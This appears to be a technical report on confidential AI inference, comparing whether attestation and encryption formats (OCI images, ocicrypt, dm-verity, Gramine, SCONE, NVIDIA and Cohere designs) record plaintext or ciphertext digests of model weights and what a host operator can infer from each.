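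OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Pogorelec notes that all 91 public tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence, so passing them shows that the software follows the protocol but not that a particular machine is secure. The broker cannot detect an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a genuine chip. Such an attacker could sign evidence with any launch measurement and any weight digest, which would defeat all four methods.

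Siddique writes that the manifest "identifies the model weights", which could refer to a plaintext digest, a ciphertext digest or both. Two features suggest that the manifest includes a plaintext digest. It can link to a signature made with OpenSSF Model Signing, a tool that publishers use to sign model files, and the tests cover the "lineage" of models derived from other models. A ciphertext digest would be a poor basis for lineage because it changes whenever the builder encrypts the same model again. But the signing tool can also sign encrypted files, so this is only an inference.

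The broker could check the encrypted weights against a ciphertext digest in the manifest before releasing the key, but it would have to leave checking a plaintext digest to the serving software. The broker checks that Siddique and Pogorelec describe cover the manifest, the hardware and the software, so a provider that adopts WCM should confirm that its loader compares the weights with the manifest.

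## What does the operator learn from each digest?

The operator learns nothing new from a ciphertext digest, because it can compute the same digest from the encrypted file on its own disks. A plaintext digest lets the operator check a guess about which model the file contains. This works for open models, which anyone can download and hash, but not for private ones, because nobody can guess their billions of weights.

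### Where the operator can see a digest

The operator supplies much of the launch configuration. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor gives the processor a field called HOST_DATA when it finishes launching the VM, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM propose putting the hash of a workload's configuration in that field, or in a similar one on Intel's TDX. The hash hides nothing from an operator who also has the configuration. In Red Hat's *About confidential containers*, administrators compress the initdata file, convert it to Base64 text and attach it to the Kubernetes manifest, the file that describes the workload. Neither step encrypts the initdata, so anyone who can read the manifest can read any digest the initdata contains.

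The hardware signs attestation reports but does not encrypt them. A VM can send its report to the key broker over an encrypted connection, but if the service shows its attestation to every client, the operator can connect as a client and read it. Recording the digest in a runtime register does not hide it either. The register holds H(R₀ ‖ H(M)), and the operator knows R₀, so it can compute this value for any model it suspects and compare the two. The VM may also send an event log that lists the individual measurements, including the full digest, so that a verifier can recompute the register.

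An operator that runs the key broker can also read its logs. AWS KMS, for example, writes the labels in an encryption context to Amazon's audit log in plaintext.

A ciphertext digest is safe to show the operator in any of these places. Someone who can read the logs but not the storage would learn only which sites hold the same encrypted file.

### Confirming a guess

Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, in *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication* (2013), measure how predictable a file is by its min-entropy, H∞:

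max Pr[M = x] = 2^(−H∞(M))

The left side is the probability that an attacker's best single guess, x, is correct, which depends on what the attacker knows. *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2008) gives the example of a form letter from a bank. The PDF may be millions of bytes long, but it has little entropy for someone who received the same letter with a few fields changed.

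A large weight file can also have little min-entropy. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026. If each repository holds one model and the operator is sure that a service runs one of these models unmodified, the service's 140 GB weight file has at most log₂(2,751,212) ≈ 21.4 bits of min-entropy.

The operator may not have to download the candidates. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, each large file on the site has a pointer file that gives its SHA-256 digest and exact size in bytes. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,688,779 model files on the site. At 40 bytes per file, a table of their digests and sizes would take up about 230 MB.

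Suppose a company sells an assistant it calls proprietary, and its attestation includes a plaintext digest that begins 4ec71fd5. The operator searches its table and finds the full digest on a public Hugging Face page, *Llama-2-7b-hf / model-00001-of-00002.safetensors*. The page is for a 9.98 GB file that a user uploaded, the first of two that make up a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The operator now knows, without decrypting anything, that the assistant runs on Llama 2.

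A match identifies the weights but not where the company got them. Wang and colleagues found that 1,182,818 of the files, about a fifth, were exact duplicates. Many users had uploaded popular models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B without changing them.

The lookup works only if the service's digest covers the same bytes as the published one. If the provider joins the two files, or packs them into a disk image as Modelwrap does, the operator has to download each candidate model, join or pack its files the same way, and hash the result. That takes longer but requires no secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports that hashing a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute.

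A failed search proves little, because a company that wants to disguise Llama 2 only has to edit the file's header.

### Searching for a modified model

A digest does not show how close a guess is, so the operator cannot start from a public model and improve its guess step by step, but must try every possible version. Wilcox-O'Hearn calls this the "learn-the-remaining-information" attack. For example, someone who knows the text of a bank's letter except for the account number can try account numbers until one produces a match. An attacker who can perform 2^64 computations can learn at most 64 unknown bits this way.

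Some changes to a public model can produce only a small number of possible files. If a provider reduces the weights to 4 bits with a public tool and standard settings, the operator can probably reproduce the file. With a thousand popular models and 20 common settings, the operator would have 20,000 candidates to check.

A single flipped bit is harder to find. A 140 GB file has about 2^40 bits, and SHA-256 processes 64 bytes per step. Even if the operator saves the hash state up to the changed bit, it has to hash an average of 70 GB for each candidate. That takes about 2^30 steps, so trying every position would take about 2^70. A hash tree like Modelwrap's lets a loader check one block quickly, but it would also let the operator test each candidate by recomputing only five 4 KB hashes, reducing the total to about 2^48 steps.

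The operator cannot feasibly guess the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues estimate from simulations that a fine-tuned model typically differs from its base by 3.5 to 6 bits per weight, and found that most differences are in the least significant bits. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is at least 245 billion changed bits. Even if the operator could predict all but a billionth of them, 245 unknown bits would remain.

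### What equal digests reveal

The operator can tell that two plaintext digests are equal without guessing what the model is. Suppose a provider encrypts its model separately for 20 customers, and the same operator hosts them all. The encrypted files look unrelated, but if the attestations contain plaintext digests, the operator might see that 19 customers run the same model and one runs a different model, perhaps made for that customer. The operator would also notice if two competing companies sold the same weights under different names.

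The operator can learn more by comparing digests over time. If the encrypted file changes in March but the plaintext digest does not, the provider has only re-encrypted the same weights. If both change in April, there is a new model. If the plaintext digest returns to its March value in May, the provider has restored the previous model, which suggests a problem with the new one. Without the plaintext digest, the operator would see three new files and could not tell these events apart, unless the provider reused an old encrypted file.

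Public records can add to what a digest reveals. *Attestable Audits* proposes publishing its attestations in a public transparency log. These attestations link a model's hash to its lower-precision version and its test results. The records are meant for clients, but an operator who sees the digest can look them up too.

Digests of parts of a model reveal more than a digest of the whole. Lan and colleagues hashed each tensor (an array of weights) in 2,890 models and found that only 741,689 of the 961,509 tensors were unique. If a provider fine-tunes only some layers of an open model, a list of tensor digests could identify the original even though the digest of the whole file would not match. A hash tree over the decrypted weights has the same problem for 4 KB blocks, so the provider should encrypt the tree along with the weights.

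### Do hashes of private values reveal nothing?

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Duddu and He, describes a system in which several parties give private data to a language model inside a TEE. An appendix claims that "hashes of private values reveal nothing about their plaintext." The hash function is plain SHA-256.

This is close to true for the weights in the paper's design. The digest covers a public model, such as Gemma 2 9B, together with an adapter that the researchers trained. The adapter adds about 2.1% to the parameter count, which is far too many values to guess. If the system ran the public model without the adapter, anyone could identify the model by hashing the published weights and comparing the digests.

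The claim is false for short inputs. The system attests to a party's input x by computing

h = SHA-256(x)

σ = Sign(h, nonce)

In one of the paper's examples, the parties submit lists of drugs they prescribe, and Alice's list is warfarin and aspirin. Someone who sees h and knows how the software formats a list could recover her list by hashing every ordered pair from a catalogue of 2,000 drugs. There are about 4 million pairs, which a laptop can hash in seconds. The nonce does not prevent this because it is outside the hash. The same input therefore always gives the same h, so an observer can also tell when Alice resubmits a list.

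The main text of the paper describes combining several parties' results in a hash tree. It claims only that the digests reveal nothing "with salted leaves", meaning that each result is hashed together with a random value. The appendix's formula for inputs has no such value. Adding a secret random value would fix the problem.

### Encryption keys derived from the file

Confirmation attacks were already known in cloud storage. A storage company can save space by keeping one copy of a file that many customers upload, but this doesn't work if each customer encrypts the file with a different key. "Convergent encryption" solves the problem by deriving the key from the file:

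K = H(M)

C = E(K, M)

T = H(C)

Two customers with the same file produce the same ciphertext, C, and the server detects the duplicate by its tag, T. But an attacker who suspects that the file is M′ can derive a key from M′, encrypt M′ with that key and compare the result with C.

Bellare and colleagues call the general method message-locked encryption. They point out that no version of it can hide a file that comes from a known set, because an attacker can find the right file among s candidates in about s trials. Their definition of privacy therefore covers only files with high min-entropy.

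With this method, all of a model provider's regional partners would produce the same encrypted file, so one ciphertext digest would cover every copy. But anyone with the encrypted file could use it to check a guess at the weights as easily as with a plaintext digest. Publishing H(K) as a key commitment would allow the same check, because K is no longer random. Publishing the plaintext digest, H(M), would reveal the data key and let anyone with the encrypted file decrypt the weights. A randomly generated data key avoids all three problems.

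### Ways to hide the digest

A provider can publish a commitment to the digest instead of the digest itself:

D = H(r ‖ H(M))

Here r is a random 32-byte secret. The provider puts D in the policy and sends r to the loader along with the data key. After decrypting the weights, the loader computes D and compares it with the value in the policy.

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that nobody can later claim it was made for a different model. With this formula, breaking the binding property would require a SHA-256 collision. If the provider chooses a new r for each customer and each update, the operator cannot tell when two models are the same.

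The random value r must be kept secret from the operator, unlike a password salt, which is often stored next to the hash. If the operator knew r, it could put all 5.7 million published digests through the formula in seconds. Using H(r ‖ M) would force it to hash the weights themselves, but it could skip every candidate of the wrong size.

A provider with many models might prefer a keyed digest:

D = HMAC(k, H(M))

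HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash function. One key, k, can cover many models, but the same model always gives the same D under that key, so each customer should have its own. Tahoe-LAFS, an encrypted storage system, similarly protects convergent encryption by mixing a secret into the file's key. Wilcox-O'Hearn notes that anyone who knows the secret can still carry out the attacks. *Convergence Secret*, on the Tahoe-LAFS wiki, gives the example of someone confirming that a user has stored a banned book.

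Another option is to keep H(M) in encrypted metadata, where the loader can check it but the operator cannot read it. Ocicrypt, a library for encrypting container images, does this. As with a wrapped key, the loader must also confirm that the metadata comes from the provider. Li and colleagues instead put the plaintext digest of their private adapter in associated data, which does not hide it from the operator. Nobody could guess the adapter from its digest, but an operator could see that two packages contain the same adapter.

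The provider can also disclose the model's identity to named verifiers. The attestation contains D, and the provider sends r to a regulator over an encrypted connection. The regulator computes H(r ‖ H(M)) for the model it approved and compares the result with D. No technical measure stops the regulator from passing r to the operator, so this method suits a short list of trusted organisations.

| What the operator sees | Who can test a guess | Are equal models visible? |
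|---|---|---|
| H(M) | Anyone | Yes |
| Commitment with a new r each time | Anyone who has that r | No |
| Keyed digest | Anyone who has k | Yes, under the same key |
| Encrypted metadata only | Provider and loader | No |

### Public checks and secrecy

If any client can compare a digest with a known model, the operator can do the same for every model on Hugging Face. Changing the hash function would not prevent this, because the client and the operator have the same information.

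The check could instead require a server's help, so that the server can limit the number of guesses. *DupLESS* (Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, 2013) does this for storage, with a key server that helps derive each file's key. According to an estimate on the project's page, DupLESS slows an attacker to about three guesses a second if the set of possible files is much larger than 2 million. There are only slightly more than 2 million public model repositories, and an operator could try the most popular ones first.

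A provider that advertises an open model has no reason to hide the model's digest. Luck and colleagues likewise say that an audit of an open model does not need a commitment to the weights.

For a closed model, an auditor can receive r, test the model and sign D together with the results. A client who finds the same D in the service's attestation knows that the service runs the model the auditor tested, without learning which model it is. But unless the auditor signs a new D for each deployment, D must stay the same wherever the model runs, which again lets the operator recognise when two deployments run the same model.

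Some systems hide the weights even from the auditor by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a setting in which the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and proves that each answer came from weights matching that commitment. The proof doesn't identify those weights as any particular model. A good audit result can also be misleading if the provider has seen the audit data in advance. Luck and colleagues built a model that scored over 99% on such an audit but less than 30% on new data of the same kind.

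Hiding the digest also protects a company that sells Llama 2 as its own work. A customer who runs the service on its own premises could use a plaintext digest to find out that it is paying for a free model. A customer who accepts a commitment instead could ask for an independent auditor to compare the weights with public models. The auditor should compare the weight values rather than their digests.

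### What the operator sees anyway

AES-GCM does not hide the size of a file. In the 140 GB example with 1 MiB segments, the operator can subtract 2,136,240 bytes of tags and the length of the header from the size of the encrypted file to get the exact size of the weight file. Wilcox-O'Hearn warns that an exact size can confirm a guess if few likely files have that size. The size of a weight file often reveals the base model but not the fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged. If each tensor were encrypted as a separate file, the sizes would also reveal much of the network's structure.

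Padding the weights to a whole number of gigabytes before encryption would add at most about 0.7% to a 140 GB file and hide the weights' exact size, though the operator could still estimate the number of parameters. The loader should check that the padding contains only zeros, because a dishonest provider could otherwise use the space for a second model that decrypts under another key.

The operator also sees when a new file arrives and when the VMs restart. A provider could hide which deliveries contain a new model by re-encrypting and sending the weights every month, whether or not they had changed. This would mean transferring 140 GB to each site each time, and the operator would still notice an urgent update sent outside the schedule.

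An operator that can use the service as a client can also learn about the model by sending the same prompts to the service and to public models and comparing the answers, even if it never sees a digest.

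## Which digests do existing formats and systems name?

Encrypted container images contain digests of both the encrypted and the decrypted data, and the operator can normally read both digests. For encrypted disks and the file systems of protected programs, the digest usually covers either the encrypted or the decrypted data, depending on how the provider sets them up. The research design *Attestable Audits* hashes the decrypted model. Cohere, an AI company that serves models from TEEs, documents the fields its clients can check but doesn't identify any of them as a digest of the weights.

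### Three versions of a container layer

A container image packages a program and the files it needs into archives called layers, so a provider can put the model weights in a separate layer and encrypt only that layer. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) defines the standard format. An OCI image also has a configuration, which holds settings and history, and a manifest, which lists the image's parts.

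An OCI image manifest gives the size and digest of each layer. The digest is a hash of the layer's bytes, so the manifest of an encrypted image contains ciphertext digests. The specification recommends checking the size and then the digest before heavy processing. For an encrypted layer, this means checking the ciphertext digest, H(C), before decryption.

The configuration contains a second hash of each layer, called the DiffID. The copy of the configuration specification hosted by DragonFly BSD defines it as the digest of the layer's uncompressed archive. Build tools often compress layers before storing them, so a layer of weights can have three versions:

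U = the uncompressed archive

Z = Compress(U)

C = Enc(K, N, Z)

The manifest names H(C) and the configuration names H(U). Each digest has its own field, which avoids the ambiguity of the SUIT draft, where one field can contain either. The software that encrypts the layer also records H(Z).

That software is usually ocicrypt (2026), a library that implements image encryption for the OCI format. In version 1.1.9, the code in *encryption.go* encrypts the layer with a new random key, then copies the digest of the unencrypted layer into a set of private options. That digest is H(Z) if the layer was compressed and H(U) if not.

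The private options also contain the key. The library wraps them for each recipient, so the operator cannot read the digest there. ocicrypt's *package blockcipher*, the documentation for version 1.2.1, describes the field as meant for verification. However, the decryption function in the source file returns the digest with the decrypted data without checking that they match. The calling program has to hash the data and compare the result with the digest.

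An example from containerd, a program that runs containers, shows how encryption affects the manifest. In containerd's *imgcrypt* (2024), a user encrypts the three layers of an image containing Bash, a command-line program:

| Layer | Size before and after | Digest before | Digest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,789,669 bytes | 9d48c3bd… | 360be141… |
| 1 | 3,174,665 bytes | 7dd01fd9… | ac601e66… |
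| 2 | 340 bytes | 691cfbca… | 41e47064… |

All three digests change, but the sizes stay the same because the cipher is AES-256 in CTR mode, which adds no bytes. For authentication, ocicrypt uses HMAC-SHA256 and stores the result in the public options, which are part of the manifest. Checking the HMAC requires the key, and the documentation does not state whether the HMAC covers the encrypted or the decrypted bytes.

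### What a signature on the image covers

Berger and Lum explain in *Encrypted container images for container image security at rest* that the signature on a container image signs a hash of the manifest. Cosign, a widely used signing tool, works the same way. The signature therefore covers the ciphertext digest of every layer, the public options and the wrapped keys. It also covers the digest of the configuration, and the configuration contains the DiffIDs, so one signature on an encrypted image covers both H(C) and H(U).

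The provider has to sign the image after encrypting it, because encryption changes the manifest. It also has to sign again when it adds a customer. The library can give a new recipient access by unwrapping the private options and wrapping them again with the recipient's key. This leaves the encrypted layers and their digests unchanged, but it adds the wrapped copy to the manifest, so the manifest's digest changes and the old signature no longer matches. A provider can avoid signing again by wrapping the key once for its key broker and letting the broker decide which customers' VMs may use it.

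If the provider encrypts the same weights with a new layer key, H(C) and the manifest change, but the DiffIDs and the configuration do not. A policy could therefore use the digest of the configuration, known as the image ID, as an identifier that stays the same after re-encryption. The image ID is less precise than a hash of the weights, because editing the creation date or a setting in the configuration also changes it.

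The separate wrapped copies might allow a dishonest provider to make one layer decrypt to two models. Berger and Lum describe an older version of the library with a different cipher, in which each wrapped copy contains both the key and the nonce. Suppose the current version does the same:

- **Different keys:** The provider gives two recipients different keys for the same layer. Both keys would have to produce the same HMAC, which takes around 2^128 attempts if the HMAC uses the layer key.
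- **Different nonces:** The provider gives both recipients the same key but different nonces. If the HMAC covers only the ciphertext, it has the same value for both, so the check passes.

All recipients of a signed image share one configuration, so a recipient that compares the decrypted, uncompressed layer with the DiffID would detect either attack.

### Can the operator read a plaintext hash?

Encrypting an image does not encrypt its configuration. containerd's *ocicrypt.md* warns users about this because the configuration can contain secrets in its environment variables and commands. The same configuration contains the DiffIDs, so the operator can read H(U), the hash of the uncompressed layer. Encrypting the digest in ocicrypt's private options therefore does not hide the model's identity. If the provider stored the layer uncompressed, that digest is the same as the layer's DiffID.

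A DiffID is harder to match with a public model than a hash of the weight file is, because it covers a whole archive. The archive records each file's name, permissions, owner and modification time, and the operator has to reproduce them all.

Suppose the operator suspects that a layer contains the 9.98 GB Llama 2 file, and can guess everything except the modification time. The configuration may show when the provider created the layer. If that narrows the time to one hour, there are 3,600 possible values in whole seconds. Hashing the archive at 2 GB per second takes about 5 seconds per guess, so trying them all takes about five hours on one processor core. Some build tools set every modification time to the same fixed value to make builds repeatable, in which case one guess is enough.

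A provider can prevent the search by adding a file with 32 random bytes to the layer before encrypting it. The operator cannot read that file, so it cannot rebuild the archive, and the DiffID becomes a commitment to the weights. To check the DiffID, an auditor would need the random bytes and either the details of the archive or a copy of it.

### NVIDIA's Kubernetes profile

The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's reference architecture includes a template for recording a tested configuration. For the model, the template lists a cosign-signed OCI image whose model layers are encrypted with ocicrypt. The protected VM downloads the image itself, so it can check the signature and digests on the same copy it will decrypt.

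The template has an entry for the image's SHA-256 digest. For an OCI image, this is normally the manifest digest, which covers the encrypted layers directly and the decrypted layers through the configuration. The template has no separate entry for a digest of the decrypted weights.

NVIDIA also asks for the digest of the guest image, which contains the VM's operating system. It requires the operator's side to register this digest as a reference value before the broker releases a production key. The template does not set this condition for the image that contains the model, so a provider who wants it has to add the model image's digest to the key-release policy or have the VM refuse any other model image.

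Checking only the signature would allow a rollback to an older signed image whose key is still available. The template lists five tests that must fail safely, including a modified guest image, a GPU in the wrong mode and an attempt to run commands in the container, but none of them replaces the model's image with an older signed one.

### Hash trees above and below disk encryption

A provider can also deliver weights on an encrypted disk, with dm-verity's hash tree either above or below the dm-crypt encryption. Let M₁ to Mₙ be the blocks of the decrypted disk and C₁ to Cₙ the encrypted ones. The two possible root hashes are

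R_M = Root(M₁, …, Mₙ)

R_C = Root(C₁, …, Cₙ)

The root hash is R_M, a plaintext digest of the disk, if the tree is above the encryption, and R_C, a ciphertext digest, if the tree is below it.

Like any ciphertext digest, R_C can be checked without a key but changes when the provider encrypts the disk with a new key. An operator that rebuilds the tree can also find which blocks are damaged.

Changing a disk's password can change R_C. The LUKS2 header at the start of an encrypted disk contains wrapped copies of the disk's key, so adding or replacing a password rewrites part of the header. If the tree covers the header, the provider then needs a new root hash, even though the weights and R_M have not changed. Storing the header separately avoids this, but then something else has to protect the header from the host.

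The order also determines what happens if the VM gets the wrong key. If the tree is above the encryption, the decrypted blocks do not match R_M and the VM reports an error. If the tree is below, every block still matches R_C, and the VM decrypts it to whatever that key produces. A policy that names R_C therefore has to fix the key as well, as it would for an ordinary ciphertext digest.

A root hash over decrypted blocks could reveal a public model to the operator, but dm-verity has a feature that can prevent this. It mixes a value called a salt into the hash of every block:

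hash of block i = H(salt ‖ Mᵢ)

By default, the tool that builds the tree picks a random salt and stores it in a header next to the tree. If the provider puts the tree and this header inside the encrypted volume, the operator sees only the root hash and cannot test a guess. If the salt is on the kernel's command line, the operator can read it and test a guess.

Rebuilding the tree with a new random salt also gives a different R_M for the same weights. To identify a model by one value across many disks, a provider has to reuse the salt and the disk layout, which lets the operator see when two customers run the same model.

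### Gramine and SCONE

Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE, protects a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM. Gramine is open-source software that runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX enclaves, and it protects files in two ways.

The first is for "trusted files", which the developer lists with their SHA-256 hashes in a Gramine manifest, a settings file unrelated to the OCI manifest. SGX measures the Gramine manifest when the enclave starts, so the launch measurement also covers the hashes. Gramine refuses to open a trusted file whose contents don't match its hash. But it does not encrypt these files, so this method suits an open model that the operator may read.

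For "encrypted files", the Gramine manifest gives the files' location and the name of a key. The enclave receives the key after attestation. Authentication tags protect the files, but the manifest contains no hash of their ciphertext or plaintext. Two enclaves with the same launch measurement and key can therefore load different models. The provider can update the model without changing the measurement, and an operator may be able to restore an older model encrypted with the same key.

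A provider can combine the two methods by listing the encrypted weight file as a trusted file and having the program in the enclave decrypt it. The launch measurement then covers H(C), and the operator cannot read the weights. The provider has to write the decryption code, and each new version of the encrypted file changes the launch measurement.

SCONE, a commercial platform for SGX, names an authentication tag instead of a hash. It stores the details of each protected file, including how to decrypt and check it, in a metadata file encrypted with AES-GCM. The policy for a program contains the key and the resulting tag, and a policy server sends both to the enclave after attestation.

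The tag protects SCONE against rollback better than a key alone. If the operator restores an entire older set of files, that set's metadata file has a different tag and the enclave rejects it. When a program changes its files, the policy server can record the new tag, but weights that don't change don't need this.

As with any AES-GCM tag, somebody else who has the key could in principle build a different metadata file with the same tag.

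### The model hash in Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* uses the plaintext digest throughout and never records a hash of the encrypted file. It runs on Nitro Enclaves, which keep their files in memory and can need several times as much memory as the size of their starting image. The researchers therefore transfer the model after the enclave has started, so the launch measurement identifies the audit software but not the model.

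To run an audited model, a service's TEE first downloads the attestations from the preparation and audit steps and includes them in its own attestation. This fixes the expected hash before the provider sends the encrypted model.

Comparing the decrypted model with that hash also protects against an operator who encrypts a different model with the TEE's public key. The audit step has no expected hash, so it would accept any model, and its attestation would contain the hash of whichever model it tested.

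According to the paper's text, this attestation also covers the audit result, R, but the pseudocode attests only to the hashes:

ATTEST({H(M_q), H(AC + AD)})

M_q is the model in reduced precision, AC is the audit code and AD is the audit data. The TEE then publishes R separately. If a developer implemented the pseudocode exactly, someone who controlled the connection to the public log could publish a genuine attestation next to a false result. In the paper's toxicity test, for example, the model gave toxic output in 2.4% of cases, and the attacker could report 0.1%. Adding R to the attested data would fix this:

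ATTEST({H(M_q), H(AC + AD), R})

Once the service is running, the TEE produces a separate attestation for each answer, covering the hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The TEE encrypts the attestation for the user, who can compare the model's hash with the one in the public log and later show the attestation to a regulator.

### What Cohere lets a client verify

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is designed to hide customers' prompts from both Cohere and the cloud company that runs the machines. Customers run a small proxy program on their own side. Before each session, the proxy verifies that the processor and GPU are genuine, that their debugging features are off, that the software matches an approved policy, and that the encryption key belongs to the attested environment. If any check fails, the proxy sends no data.

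Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the measurements behind these checks. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they are in registers of a virtual security chip:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| PCR4 | The boot chain, including the kernel |
| PCR5 | The disk's partition table |
| PCR8 | Initdata, which contains the container policy and guest settings |
| PCR9 | The kernel's command line and the initial RAM disk |
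| PCR11 | The parts of the kernel image, which identify the operating system image |

The command line includes a dm-verity root hash for the VM's main file system, so PCR9 covers every file on it. On Intel's TDX, the last of four runtime registers records the workload, and Cohere gives the inference software and its configuration as examples. Neither list has an entry for the weights.

The weights could still be covered, depending on where Cohere stores them:

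- **On the main file system:** The root hash in PCR9 covers them. A client would know that they match an approved build, but the hash would also cover thousands of other files.
- **In a container image:** The container policy in PCR8 might cover them, if it names the image by digest.
- **On a separate disk or server:** None of the listed measurements for AMD covers them directly. The approved software might compare them with a digest, but the client would have to find that in its code.

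Cohere does not state which of these applies. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the code is open source and anyone can rebuild it to confirm that it produces the expected measurements. Rebuilding the code can't confirm which model is running, because compiling it doesn't produce the weights. To check the weights, a client needs an expected digest from Cohere and a measurement to compare it with.

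Each answer comes with an attestation certificate that applications can check. Cohere describes the certificate as proof of the policy, processor, GPU and software, but does not mention the model. A client can therefore be confident that approved software handled a prompt, but still relies on Cohere for the identity of the weights. This fits the product's main purpose, which is to protect prompts. Cohere already publishes signed releases with the measurements of approved workloads, and could add a digest of each model, or a commitment to one, to those releases.

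### The designs compared

In the table, "not stated" means the published documentation is unclear on that point. The last column covers the case where the provider encrypts the same weights again with a new data key. Public descriptions of OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest also do not specify whether it identifies the plaintext or the encrypted weights.

| Design | What the digest or tag covers | Who can see it | Who can check it against the data | After re-encryption |
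|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container manifest | Encrypted layer | Anyone with the manifest, including the operator | Anyone with the encrypted layer | Changes |
| ocicrypt's private options | Layer before encryption, often compressed | Recipients with a key | Recipients with a key | Same, unless the compression changes |
| Container configuration (DiffID) | Uncompressed layer | Anyone with the configuration, including the operator | Recipients with a key | Same |
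| NVIDIA's Kubernetes profile | Whole image; no separate digest of the decrypted weights | Not stated | Anyone with the image can check the encrypted layers | Changes |
| Hash tree above disk encryption | Decrypted blocks | Anyone who sees the launch settings | Provider and VM | Same, if the salt and layout stay the same |
| Hash tree below disk encryption | Encrypted blocks | Anyone who sees the launch settings | Anyone with the disk | Changes |
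| Gramine, trusted file | File as stored | Anyone with Gramine's manifest | Anyone with the file | Changes, if the listed file is encrypted |
| Gramine, encrypted file | No digest in the manifest | Does not apply | Key holders can check the tags | Launch measurement stays the same |
| SCONE | Tag of the encrypted metadata file | Policy server and enclave | Key holders | Changes |
| *Attestable Audits* | Decrypted model | Everyone, through a public log | Provider and TEE | Same |
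| Cohere | Not stated for weights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

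## When is it worth naming both digests, and what does it cost?

Naming both digests is most useful when people without the data key have to check the encrypted file and people outside the company need to know which model it contains. For a 140 GB model, the second hash takes roughly a minute of processor time. Keeping the ciphertext digests up to date is a bigger burden, because each new encryption produces another digest.

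### A record for the model and a record for each copy

A provider could put both digests in one signed document, but it would have to sign the plaintext digest again every time it encrypted the weights. Using two linked records avoids this. The model record describes the weights and changes only when they do. Each encrypted copy has its own copy record, which refers to the model record by hash.

| Field | Record | How the loader uses it |
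|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Model | Rejects versions older than the policy allows |
| Plaintext digest, H(M) | Model | Compares it with the decrypted weights |
| Hash of the model record | Copy | Finds the model record that belongs to this copy |
| Ciphertext digest, H(C) | Copy | Compares it with the encrypted file |
| Key commitment, H(K) | Copy | Compares it with a hash of the key it received |
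| Cipher and segment size | Copy | Rejects settings that its own code does not allow |
| Copy number | Copy | Rejects copies that the provider has replaced |

The model provider signs the model record, and whoever encrypts the weights, which may also be the provider, signs the copy record. The loader needs the approved signers' public keys, which the provider can build into the loader so that the launch measurement covers them. A valid signature does not show that a record is current, so the policy must specify the minimum version and copy number.

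The two-layer manifest that Tschofenig and colleagues recommend for firmware has the same structure. In their example, the distributor's manifest contains the SHA-256 hash of the author's 247-byte manifest. The second layer adds one more manifest and one more signature to verify, but the author can keep its signing key offline. A distributor that encrypts for many devices normally has to keep its signing key online, where an attacker is more likely to reach it.

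A provider with 50 customers has one model record and 50 copy records. An auditor who has tested the model needs only the model record, while a customer's storage team needs only the copy record for its own file.

### Could an existing signing format hold these records?

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest can link to OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that provides part of what is needed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file with a list of the model's files and their hashes, an optional section for annotations, and a signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate, so the publisher does not have to change the model files. To verify the model, a tool hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

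The format has no dedicated place for a key commitment, a cipher or a link between a file and its encrypted copy. Support for custom annotations was still to come when Maruseac and colleagues wrote. A provider can use OMS for encrypted weights in three ways:

- **Sign the weights before encrypting them.** The signature covers the plaintext digest, so only someone who can decrypt the weights can check it. In confidential inference, that normally means running the verification inside the TEE.
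- **Sign the encrypted file.** The operator can check the signature without a key, but it does not identify the model inside.
- **Sign both.** This produces two valid signatures, but nothing in them shows that the files contain the same model.

OMS stores its list as a statement in a more flexible underlying format called in-toto. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement names one or more files with their digests, followed by a "predicate", a block of further information whose type the author chooses. A provider could name the encrypted file and its digest in the statement, and put the hash of the model record, the key commitment and the encryption settings in the predicate. It would also have to write code to check the predicate, since the OMS tool checks only the signature and the files.

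*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, divides signed statements about models into three kinds. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, as the model record does. A provenance claim states which inputs and process somebody used to make a file, and a copy record does this for encryption. A property claim can give a test result, so an auditor could sign one about the same plaintext digest.

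The group also suggests computing a root hash over the list of files, so other documents can refer to the whole model by one value. This would be a good plaintext digest for the model record because it also covers the configuration and the tokenizer, which divides text into units. The paper mentions confidential computing only as an area for future work.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to download the model files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run the verification tool on the folder. These instructions assume the customer can read the files, so they would not work for weights that only a TEE may decrypt.

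### Five ways to end up with the wrong weights

The table compares four policies. In all four, the file uses AES-GCM segments in the STREAM arrangement, and the loader has a key that opens it. The plaintext digest comes from the provider's tests of the model, and the ciphertext digest from whoever encrypted the file.

| Case | Tag only | Ciphertext digest | Plaintext digest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
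| Operator changes a bit | Caught during decryption | Caught before decryption | Caught during decryption | Caught before decryption |
| Operator supplies an older version | Missed | Caught before decryption | Caught after decryption | Caught before decryption |
| Distributor alters the model and encrypts it | Missed | Missed | Caught after decryption | Caught after decryption |
| Provider switches to a second key | Missed | Missed | Caught after decryption | Caught after decryption |
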